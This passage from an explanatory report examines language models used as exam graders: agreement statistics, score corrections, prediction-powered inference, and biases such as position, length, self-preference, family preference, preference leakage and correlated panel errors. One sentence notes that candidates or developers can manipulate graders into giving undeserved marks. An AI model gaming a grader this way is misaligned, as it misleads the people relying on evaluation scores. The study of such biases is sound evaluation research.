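|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Software compares the answer with the key | Only in writing the key |
| Mechanical test | Software runs the candidate's program or checks its proof | Only in writing the test |
| Comparison with a reference answer | The grader decides whether the answer means the same as a correct one | In every mark, within narrow limits |
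| Marking guide, or rubric | The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a list | In every criterion |
| Choice between two answers | The grader picks the better answer or declares a tie | In every mark, often without a written standard |

Exact match suits multiple-choice questions, but it rejects "one half" if the answer key lists 0.5. A mechanical test can accept two programs that solve a problem in different ways. Neither method needs a reader, though the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified show how much the grades depend on whoever wrote the test. The other three methods need a reader, which can be a person or a model.

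*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) helped establish the use of models as graders. Most of its questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, so fixed rules couldn't mark them. A grader could choose between two answers or give each answer a score. Comparing every pair becomes impractical with many candidates, since 10 candidates form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the grader is replaced.

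### One answer, from prompt to recorded mark

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a model grader as a function,

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work to be marked, C is the context that the grader receives with it, and ŷ is the verdict. In an exam, C contains the question, the marking guide and the instructions.

The earlier warfarin question carries one mark each for the interaction, its effect, the clotting test and stopping the warfarin. The candidate might write: "The antibiotic has raised the level of warfarin in her blood. Test her clotting today and halve the dose until the result is back."

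The harness inserts the question, the guide and this answer into a fixed template, leaving out the candidate's name. The template contains instructions to consider each criterion separately, quote the words that bear on it, and end with four yes-or-no verdicts in a set format. The grader gives marks for the interaction and the clotting test, and a third because a higher level of warfarin means a stronger effect. It withholds the fourth because halving the dose isn't the same as stopping the drug. The harness searches the grader's response for the four verdicts and records 3 out of 4. It should also store the response, the template and the grader's version so that people can check the mark later.

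Two of the four verdicts were matters of judgement, and another grader could have decided them differently. The last step can also fail if the grader writes its verdicts in the wrong format. The harness then finds no verdicts, and some harnesses would record a zero for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Grading long documents takes more steps. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) covers work such as summaries of legal cases, and the rubric for those summaries took experts more than ten hours. One model extracts from the candidate's document whatever is relevant to each rubric item. GPT-4o then compares each extract with the matching part of a human expert's document. Recall is the share of items for which the candidate's document contains what the expert wrote, and precision is the share for which the expert's document contains what the candidate wrote. F1 combines the two and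 is high only if both are.

The candidates produced content for more than 67% of the required items, but the best candidate's average F1 was only 26.8%. A grader that only checked whether a document addressed each item would have given far too many marks.

### Why high agreement can mislead

The usual evidence that a grader is accurate is the percentage of answers on which it agrees with an expert. Suppose the expert and the grader each mark 85 of 100 answers correct, and they agree on 90 of the 100. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a grader that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the expert on 85.

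Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E).

A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected by chance if the grader and the expert each accepted a random 85% of the answers. Here E is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, so kappa is 0.155/0.255, or about 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 100 answers, both accept 80 and both reject 10, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. The grader therefore accepts a third of the 15 answers the expert rejects.

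A high kappa is also evidence of accurate grading only if the marks used for comparison are accurate. Ruan and colleagues found kappas between 0.81 and 0.89 when comparing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they decided to use GPT-4o alone. This is good evidence that either model would give similar marks, but weaker evidence that the marks are right, because two models can make the same mistakes.

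*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader agrees with the reference marks on a share r of the answers, the reported score can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The errors for two candidates can go in opposite directions, so an examiner can be sure of their order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, the scores must differ by more than 20 percentage points. To separate two candidates that are 2 points apart, the examiner would need more than 99% agreement.

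This is the worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also describe a plausible failure. Suppose an exam has two options per question and the examiner uses the grader's own answers as the key. The grader gets 84% of the questions right. One candidate gets 90% right and another 95%, and both are right wherever the grader is. The weaker candidate matches the key on that 84% and also on the 10% it gets wrong, because the grader is wrong on those questions too and each has only one wrong option. It scores 94%. The stronger candidate scores 84% + 5%, or 89%, because it loses a mark whenever it is right and the grader is wrong.

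With four options, the order doesn't have to reverse completely. But the ranking of ten leading models from mid-2024 changed a great deal when Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, as the key. They also simulated a grader that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. A less accurate grader can therefore be better for ranking if its mistakes affect all candidates equally, while the more accurate grader's mistakes mostly lower the scores of the best candidates.

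### How a grader's mistakes change the score

Let p be the true share of correct answers, s the grader's chance of accepting a correct answer, and c its chance of rejecting a wrong one. (Medical statisticians call s sensitivity and c specificity.) The grader will report a share

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers (s = 0.95) and rejects 85% of wrong ones (c = 0.85), a candidate with a true score of 70% gets 71%: 66.5 points from correct answers the grader accepts and 4.5 from wrong answers it lets through. A candidate with a true score of 90% gets 85.5 + 1.5, or 87%, so the real gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imperfect grader tends to overstate the scores of weak candidates and understate those of strong ones. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake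 cancel out at a true score of 75%.

Anyone who knows s and c can undo the distortion. Multiplying out the formula gives q = p(s + c − 1) + 1 − c, and therefore

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

For a reported score of 87%, the corrected score is 0.72/0.80, or 90%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

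The correction fails if s + c = 1, because the grader then accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones and its marks contain no information about p. If s + c − 1 is small but not zero, the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. At 0.1, a one-point error in q becomes a ten-point error in p. The formula can also produce impossible results. With the error rates above, a reported score of 97% would correct to 102.5%, which would indicate chance error or wrong values for s and c.

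Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual marks, and this matters most for very good candidates. Suppose a candidate gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, so p = 0.98. The same grader wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 and correctly rejects 17 of the other 20. About three quarters of the 66 answers it rejects are therefore its own mistakes. A researcher who reads the rejected answers to learn where the candidate is weak will mostly be studying the grader's mistakes, and won't see the three wrong answers that the grader accepted.

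### Position and length

The correction is easiest to use if s and c are the same for all candidates, but two well-known biases give reason to doubt that they are. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that the order of the two answers could influence graders, and that graders could prefer a longer answer even when it was no better.

Researchers detect position bias by swapping the two answers and asking the grader again. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) used this method to test 17 models that compare answers about video collections lasting some 100 hours. Weaker graders, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reversed their verdict on roughly half of the pairs. Stronger ones, such as Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were largely consistent. A grader that prefers a different answer after the swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. If it does this on half of the pairs, its accuracy over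 both orders can't exceed 75%.

Reversals alone don't prove a bias towards one position, since a grader that tossed a coin would also reverse half of its verdicts. Some randomness is normal. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at an ordinary randomness setting. A position bias appears as too many verdicts for one position. Examiners can correct for it by asking in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie, which doubles the amount of marking. Choosing the order at random avoids the extra marking and turns the bias into noise.

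Length is harder to deal with, because longer answers are sometimes better. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores. When *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* adjusted a grader's choices for length, the grader got worse at finding the best summaries. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the grader found 58% of the top two answers without the adjustment and 52% with it. Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which itself tends to reward detail. The adjustment helped on LLM-Bar, where human reference marks don't favour length. An examiner therefore needs reference marks to tell whether a preference for long answers is a bias.

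If a grader's preference for longer answers is a bias, the grader will accept more wrong answers from a wordy candidate than from a terse one, apart from any preference for its own or a related model's output. A candidate or its developer can also manipulate some graders into giving undeserved marks.

### Correcting many marks with a few

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat a model's marks as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts. Combining verdicts averages out random errors but can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time.

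A small set of reference marks can. The method called prediction-powered inference uses the grader's marks for a large set of answers, and both the grader's and the experts' marks for a small random sample:

estimate = average grader mark in the large set + average of (reference mark − grader mark) in the small set.

Suppose the grader accepts 87% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark another 200 answers, chosen at random, and accept 180 (90%), while the grader accepts 174 (87%) of the same 200. The grader's acceptance rate on this sample is 3 percentage points too low. We can correct for this without knowing s or c by adding 3 points to the grader's 87% on the 10,000 answers, which gives an estimate of 90%.

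If s is 0.95 and c is 0.85, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 expert marks alone. A refined version gives the grader's marks only as much weight as they deserve:

estimate = average reference mark + λ × (average grader mark in the large set − average grader mark in the small set).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. If the grader is useless, the best λ is close to zero, so including the grader does little harm.

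The same 200 expert marks could instead be used to estimate s and c for the Rogan–Gladen formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance. But Lee and colleagues emphasise that the formula stays correct even when the experts marked answers from a better or worse candidate than the present one, as long as s and c haven't changed. Suppose the experts marked answers from last year's candidate, whose true score was 70% and whose reported score was 71%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract one point from the new candidate's reported 87% and give 86%, while the formula would give the correct score of 90%.

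Reusing old reference marks saves a lot of expert time, but s and c can depend on the candidate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade the answers of two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The quantity s + c − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

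Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen formula with one shared set of reference marks put it 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49), because dividing by s + c − 1 magnified the mismatch. Prediction-powered inference with separate reference marks for each candidate correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. In mathematics, the two candidates were practically level and s + c − 1 didn't clearly differ between them, yet the formula with shared marks still gave a gap of 8.9 points.

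These results show that a corrected score can be wrong despite a narrow interval if the correction is based on another candidate's answers. They cover only two small candidates on one benchmark, so they don't show how often this happens. Fiedler recommends publishing s, c and s + c − 1 for each candidate, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the grader does badly.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with s = 0.9, c = 0.7 and a reported score of 30% needs about 200 reference marks for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points, however many answers it marks. They also asked whether it is better to use a fixed number of human marks to estimate s and c or to mark the candidate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, direct marking gave less variable results than the Rogan–Gladen correction with all seven graders. Claude Opus 4.6 was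 close to the point where the correction would give less variable results. On AlpacaEval, an easier set to judge, GPT-4.1-mini was past that point.

### A limit on what model marks can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the grader is no more accurate than the candidate, its marks can at best halve the number of human marks needed for a given precision, even with better statistics.

The theorem applies when each answer is marked either right or wrong. The reference marks come from a random sample of answers, and the estimate of the candidate's score must be correct on average without a detailed model of the individual questions. The grader's rate of agreement with the reference marks must be at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score. When marking an answer is about as hard as giving one, this upper limit is a natural way to express that the grader is no more accurate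 than the candidate.

In the first part of the proof, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of estimates that are correct on average. It shows that no such method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. That method makes each reference mark worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

marks, where ρ is the correlation between the reference marks and the grader's marks. The limit holds even if the grader marks an unlimited number of answers. When expert and grader accept the same share of answers, ρ equals Cohen's kappa. In the earlier example with 90% agreement, kappa was 0.61, so 100 reference marks could do the work of about 159.

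The second part of the proof shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the theorem's conditions. Dorner and colleagues consider every possible split of the grader's mistakes between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. The limit of one half comes from a grader whose only mistakes are rejecting correct answers.

Even this grader helps little. Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader agrees with the reference marks on 90 of the 100. If it rejects all 10 wrong answers, its 10 mistakes must be rejections of correct ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, but so are half of the 20 it rejects, so the examiner can't tell from a rejection whether an answer is right or wrong.

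Without a grader, the variance of a single mark is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With the grader, the remaining variance comes from the 20% of answers it rejects, half of which are correct. Each of these has a variance of 0.25, so the average across all answers is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The ratio is 1.8, so 100 reference marks with the grader are as precise as 180 without it. For a candidate with true score p, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2p, which approaches 2 as p approaches 1. If the grader instead accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones out of 100, its agreement is still 90%, but the ratio is only about 1.25.

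Real graders did no better than the theorem suggests. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the gain from using GPT-4 as the grader was below two for all six candidates. Using the grader's degree of confidence in an answer, instead of a plain yes or no, increased the gain slightly, but it remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

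Halving the number of reference marks needed is still valuable when experts do the marking, as with GDPval. The possible saving also grows as the grader improves relative to the candidate. If the grader's error rate is at least ε times the candidate's, the number of reference marks needed falls by at most a factor of 2/ε. A grader with half the candidate's error rate could therefore reduce it by up to a factor of four.

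### When a model grader is worth using

Under the theorem, model graders can help most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose a candidate solves 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems with numerical answers. A grader with the answer key doesn't need to be able to solve the problems. It only has to recognise whether two expressions are equal, and might be right 98% of the time about both correct and wrong answers. Under these assumptions ρ² is about 0.92, so 100 reference marks used with the grader are as informative as about 1,200 without it. This is a strong argument for writing reference answers or detailed rubrics before using a model to mark.

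Model graders are also cheaper and faster than people. Islam and Song paid about $4.70 a pair for people to check a sample of 152 pairs of answers, while their automated checks cost about 50 cents a pair. A model can mark every answer on the day a candidate becomes available, which helps developers who test many versions during training and can't wait for a panel of specialists each time.

Expert marks also vary with the people who give them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions that company executives face, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts. A model grader can mark this year's candidate and last year's in the same way if the examiner keeps the same version of the grader and the same template. The marks will still vary a little between runs, and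 a consistent bias will affect both years.

The advantages shrink when the grader has to find the evidence itself. In Islam and Song's test, the best grader chose the intended answer in 75.4% of pairs, while people agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of the pairs they checked. Accuracy fell steadily as the video collection grew from one hour to 100 hours, and the best search method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time. For open-ended work, *EuroExec* still concludes human evaluation is the best method, despite its cost.

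## When the grader is related to the candidate

A grader that makes mistakes equally often for every candidate shrinks the gaps between their scores but leaves the candidates in the right order. But a grader related to one candidate may accept that candidate's wrong answers more often than its rivals' wrong answers, which can rank it above a better candidate.

Suppose candidate A gets 70% of an exam right and candidate B gets 72%. The grader accepts 95% of correct answers from both (s = 0.95). But it comes from A's developer, and it rejects only 80% of A's wrong answers (c = 0.80), compared with 90% of B's (c = 0.90). The error formula for a model grader then gives these reported scores:

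A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%

B: 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 71.2%

A leads by 1.3 points although it is 2 points worse. If c had been 0.80 for both, B would have scored 74.0% and kept its lead. A smaller difference in leniency would still put A ahead. If the grader accepts 10% of B's wrong answers, it only has to accept 16% of A's.

A longer exam only makes the wrong order look more certain, because the grader is just as lenient with A on the new questions. Correcting both scores with the same value of c slightly widens A's false lead. With c = 0.85, the corrected scores are about 71.9% and 70.3%, a gap of 1.6 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *UDA* that preference bias leads different graders to rank the same models inconsistently.

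A grader can favour a related candidate in at least four ways. It can prefer its own output (self-preference), the output of models from the same developer or lineage (family preference), or the output of a model that learned from text the grader wrote (preference leakage). It can also accept wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the candidate, even if it has no preference for the candidate's output. Hiding the author's name may help with the first three but doesn't prevent shared mistakes.

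### Measuring self-preference

A simple test for self-preference is to show a model pairs of answers, one its own and one from a rival, and count how often it picks its own. But a high count can reflect good judgement, because a strong model's answers may be better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, deal with this by subtracting reference marks. They assume that the score a grader gives an answer is roughly the answer's quality plus a bias. Let δ be the difference in quality between the grader's own answer and the rival's, and b the grader's bias towards its own. The probability that the grader picks its own answer is then σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. An unbiased grader would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). Self-preference is the average difference over all questions:

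self-preference = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

A model's bias towards its own answers can be measured as the share of comparisons it wins when it grades itself, minus the share it wins under the reference marks. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the reference marks gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Using Llama's grades of the same pairs as the baseline would wrongly suggest that Qwen favoured itself, because Llama gave Qwen a win rate of only 50.0%.

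Chen and colleagues ran this test on 500 questions from each of three sets, covering general instructions, translation from German and common misconceptions. The grader saw each pair in both orders, to cancel out position bias. Three other models, none from the families under test, supplied the reference marks by majority vote.

Smaller models showed much more self-preference. When Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B graded each other's answers and their own, the smaller one favoured its own answers by 21.6 points and the larger one by 0.4. For Qwen2.5 models, each paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, self-preference ranged from 41.7 points for the smallest, with half a billion weights, to 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion.

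The largest of these figures may have little to do with self-preference. Suppose the smallest Qwen model deserves to win 5% of its comparisons with a model 140 times its size. If it can't tell good answers from bad and chooses at random, it will pick its own answer 50% of the time, and its measured self-preference will be 45 points. The method therefore can't separate bias from incompetence when a weak grader faces a strong rival.

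The smallest figures are uncertain too, because the reference marks come from models. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the model and human marks agreed 74% of the time and gave win rates of 66% and 63%. A self-preference of one or two points is smaller than that three-point difference. The results show that some small models are poor judges of their own work, but not whether the larger ones are unbiased.

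### Whether stronger models are fairer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and held quality constant differently, by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Each model answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

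Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the model made it in both orders. To see how often a grader picks a particular answer anyway, the researchers also had it compare pairs that other models had written, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing the target.

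LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2% of the time, so its self-preference was −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had scores close to zero.

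Stronger models were not consistently fairer graders. The average quality of a model's answers showed no clear relationship with its self-preference. Yang and colleagues also measured how well each model could grade, using pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of them favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and only three fell in between. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 each picked the better answer 82% of the time, but one favoured itself by 2.4 points and the other by 22.6.

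These results also have weaknesses. The two models that set the quality scores differed by 0.54 points on average. Answers counted as equal if their scores were within about half that distance, so in many "equal" pairs one answer may have been better. People who sorted deliberately difficult cases agreed with the classification 79.8% of the time.

The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to cancel out general preferences, such as one for long answers. But a grader that prefers long answers will choose the target when it is longer and reject it when it is shorter, so the preference averages out of the baseline. If the same grader also writes long answers, it will still appear to prefer its own after the subtraction. The subtraction mainly corrects for graders that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. The figures for individual task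 types are unreliable, since two tables in the paper give different values for the same model (0.86 and 0.336 in one case).

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues compared models across a huge range of sizes, and the smallest could hardly grade at all. Yang and colleagues found no reason to assume that, among models that can grade competently, the stronger one is fairer. A developer that uses its best model as the grader therefore still needs to test it for self-preference.

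### When preferring one's own answer is correct

When questions have checkable answers, researchers can see whether a model was right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this across several model families. Models that were better at a task also graded it more accurately, and much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly on questions that the grader itself had got wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but they showed more harmful bias on the ones they missed.

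In an exam, a strong model's self-preference may therefore barely affect the marks on its correct answers but lower c on its few wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly and, when it grades itself, accepts all of those answers and half of its wrong ones. Its reported score will be 95%, which is five points too high, and that error is larger than the gap between many leading models.

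*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* retested the earlier evidence of self-preference, accounting for how well the grader evaluates in general. Only 51% of the examples were still statistically significant, but they contained 89.6% of the total self-preference. Much of the evidence for weak self-preference may therefore reflect poor grading, while most of the strong cases remain significant.

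### Blind grading and labels

In August 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST published *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, which reports an experiment that removed writing style altogether. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 ready-made story elements, each a single sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style. Thirty times, each model chose the 20 elements it judged most useful for a story. The models then graded all 300 selections on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

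The selections contained no text by any of the models, so a grader couldn't recognise its own phrasing. They still differed by model, and about half the time a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a given selection.

Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly, so they were probably good. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model,

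score = β₀ + β × (own selection) + grader's severity + selector's quality + effect of the individual selection,

in which β is the self-preference that remains. With all ten graders, β was 0.18 points. Two of the graders gave nearly every selection much the same marks, and without them β fell to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

On average, then, self-preference disappeared, but biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. When the researchers let β vary between graders, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the scale, which is large compared with the average effect. This fits with Yang and colleagues' finding that some models favour themselves and others don't. A developer who uses one grader needs to know that grader's bias, and an average near zero across ten models is little help in estimating it.

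Chae and colleagues then took pairs of selections that a grader had scored almost equally, one its own and one from another model, and showed the grader each selection labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made almost no difference (0.02). All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six models raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them under the "own" label.

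The effect also appeared in a more ordinary task, grading 90 research proposals that the models had written and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A label can therefore bias scores upward on some criteria and downward on others.

This is strong evidence that an examiner should never tell a grader who wrote an answer, but weaker evidence that blind grading is enough for an exam, where candidates answer in their own words.

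### Family preference

Many developers grade a new model with an older one of their own, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. This avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but the grader can still favour a related model.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues measured this in *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026), using four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a grader from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 graders). No grader judged its own answers. If a grader's choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

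The researchers write the average support that grader j gives to candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is how strong the candidate family is and γ_jc is the extra support that this particular grader gives it. A natural way to look for bias is to compare the support a grader gives its own family with the support it gives the others. But that difference works out at 4/3 × (b + γ), so it contains the family's strength. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate the same and change the grader. They compare the support a family receives from its own grader with the support it receives from the other three. Strength then cancels out, which leaves 4/3 × γ.

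| Candidate family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other graders | Corrected bias (points) | Bias in the natural comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi were equally biased, but the natural comparison makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

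All the graders judge the same answers, so the quality of those answers can't explain the corrected differences. A grader could still be better at recognising real strengths in its relatives' answers. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them, and two annotators agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 could be matched with the graders' judgements. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical analysis of those 248 pairs left the family effect practically unchanged (its coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). The human verdicts were noisy, with a kappa of only 0.48 between the annotators, so they don't rule out small differences in quality.

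Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Graders assigned about twice the probability per word fragment to text from their own model family as to other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the family coefficient by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, and this result doesn't prove it, since good answers might also be more predictable to a model.

The true preference may also be larger than the table shows. In 55.4% of pairs, the graders changed their choice when the order changed. Each of these pairs counted as a tie, which hides any preference. In the remaining pairs, the average bias was 21 points instead of 6.7, although those pairs aren't a representative sample. The study's main limitation is that all the models date from 2024. None was a closed commercial model.

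Family preference has also appeared in image captioning. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures, then grade each other's captions as well as their own. After adjusting for how generous each grader was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions and that models within some families favoured each other's. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible.

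### Training on the grader's output

Training data can also connect models from different developers. A company can train a small model cheaply on sample answers written by another company's large model. The small model, called the "student", can pick up the large model's style and some of its opinions. If the large model later serves as grader, it will be grading a model trained to imitate it.

To measure this fairly, researchers need two graders and a student of each. Both graders compare the same answers from the two students, so differences in answer quality can't explain why each grader might give its own student a higher win rate than the other grader does. Dawei Li and colleagues, who named the problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025), found that each grader clearly favoured its own student. The bias was stronger with smaller students and on certain types of question, and hardest to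 detect on subjective questions.

Preference leakage makes it hard to verify that a grader and a candidate are unrelated. An outsider can see which company released a model but seldom knows where its training examples came from. A small company could train its model on Claude's answers, choose Claude as an apparently independent grader, and report an inflated score without intending to mislead anyone.

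Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. The two models' self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their own developers had trained. The shared training may have reduced the bias, or it may have made the models write and judge alike. In the second case, each would favour the other about as much as itself, and a test that compares the two would not detect the bias.

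### Shared mistakes

A grader with no preference for any author can still favour a candidate that makes the same mistakes. In the example of A and B, suppose the grader accepts one in ten of the wrong answers it doesn't share. If it shares one in nine of A's mistakes and accepts all of those, it accepts 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1, or 20%, of A's wrong answers. A gave 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, so about three shared mistakes are enough to reverse the ranking.

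Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so researchers have to allow for accuracy when they measure whether models share mistakes. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and make unrelated mistakes, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they should agree about 65% of the time. Only agreement above that rate suggests that the models are alike.

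Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a similarity measure called CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Awuni and colleagues' summary, they found that graders favour models that behave like them. A grader can therefore be biased towards a model from a different developer.

### How many opinions a panel contains

If one grader can't be trusted, several can grade the same answers and the majority vote can decide. This helps less the more often the graders are wrong about the same answers.

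Suppose each of n graders has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

A panel of m independent graders would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With five graders and ρ = 0.6, the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more graders helps very little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

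*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer served as the key. On 1,000 items the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

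The table covers this task (MNLI), the same task with other sentences (SNLI), choosing between two explanations for a story (AlphaNLI), and choosing between two answers from AI models (RewardBench). The last column is the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicted if the nine models had made their mistakes independently.

| Test | Effective number of graders | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader | Predicted for independent graders |
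|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a negligible 0.2 points. A panel can still be a reasonable choice for examiners who have no reference marks, since they can't tell which member is best. When all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders would almost never all make the same mistake. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate graders, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy.

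Choosing models from different families didn't solve the problem. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different families, and the highest error correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.44, barely more than the 0.39 for other pairs. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

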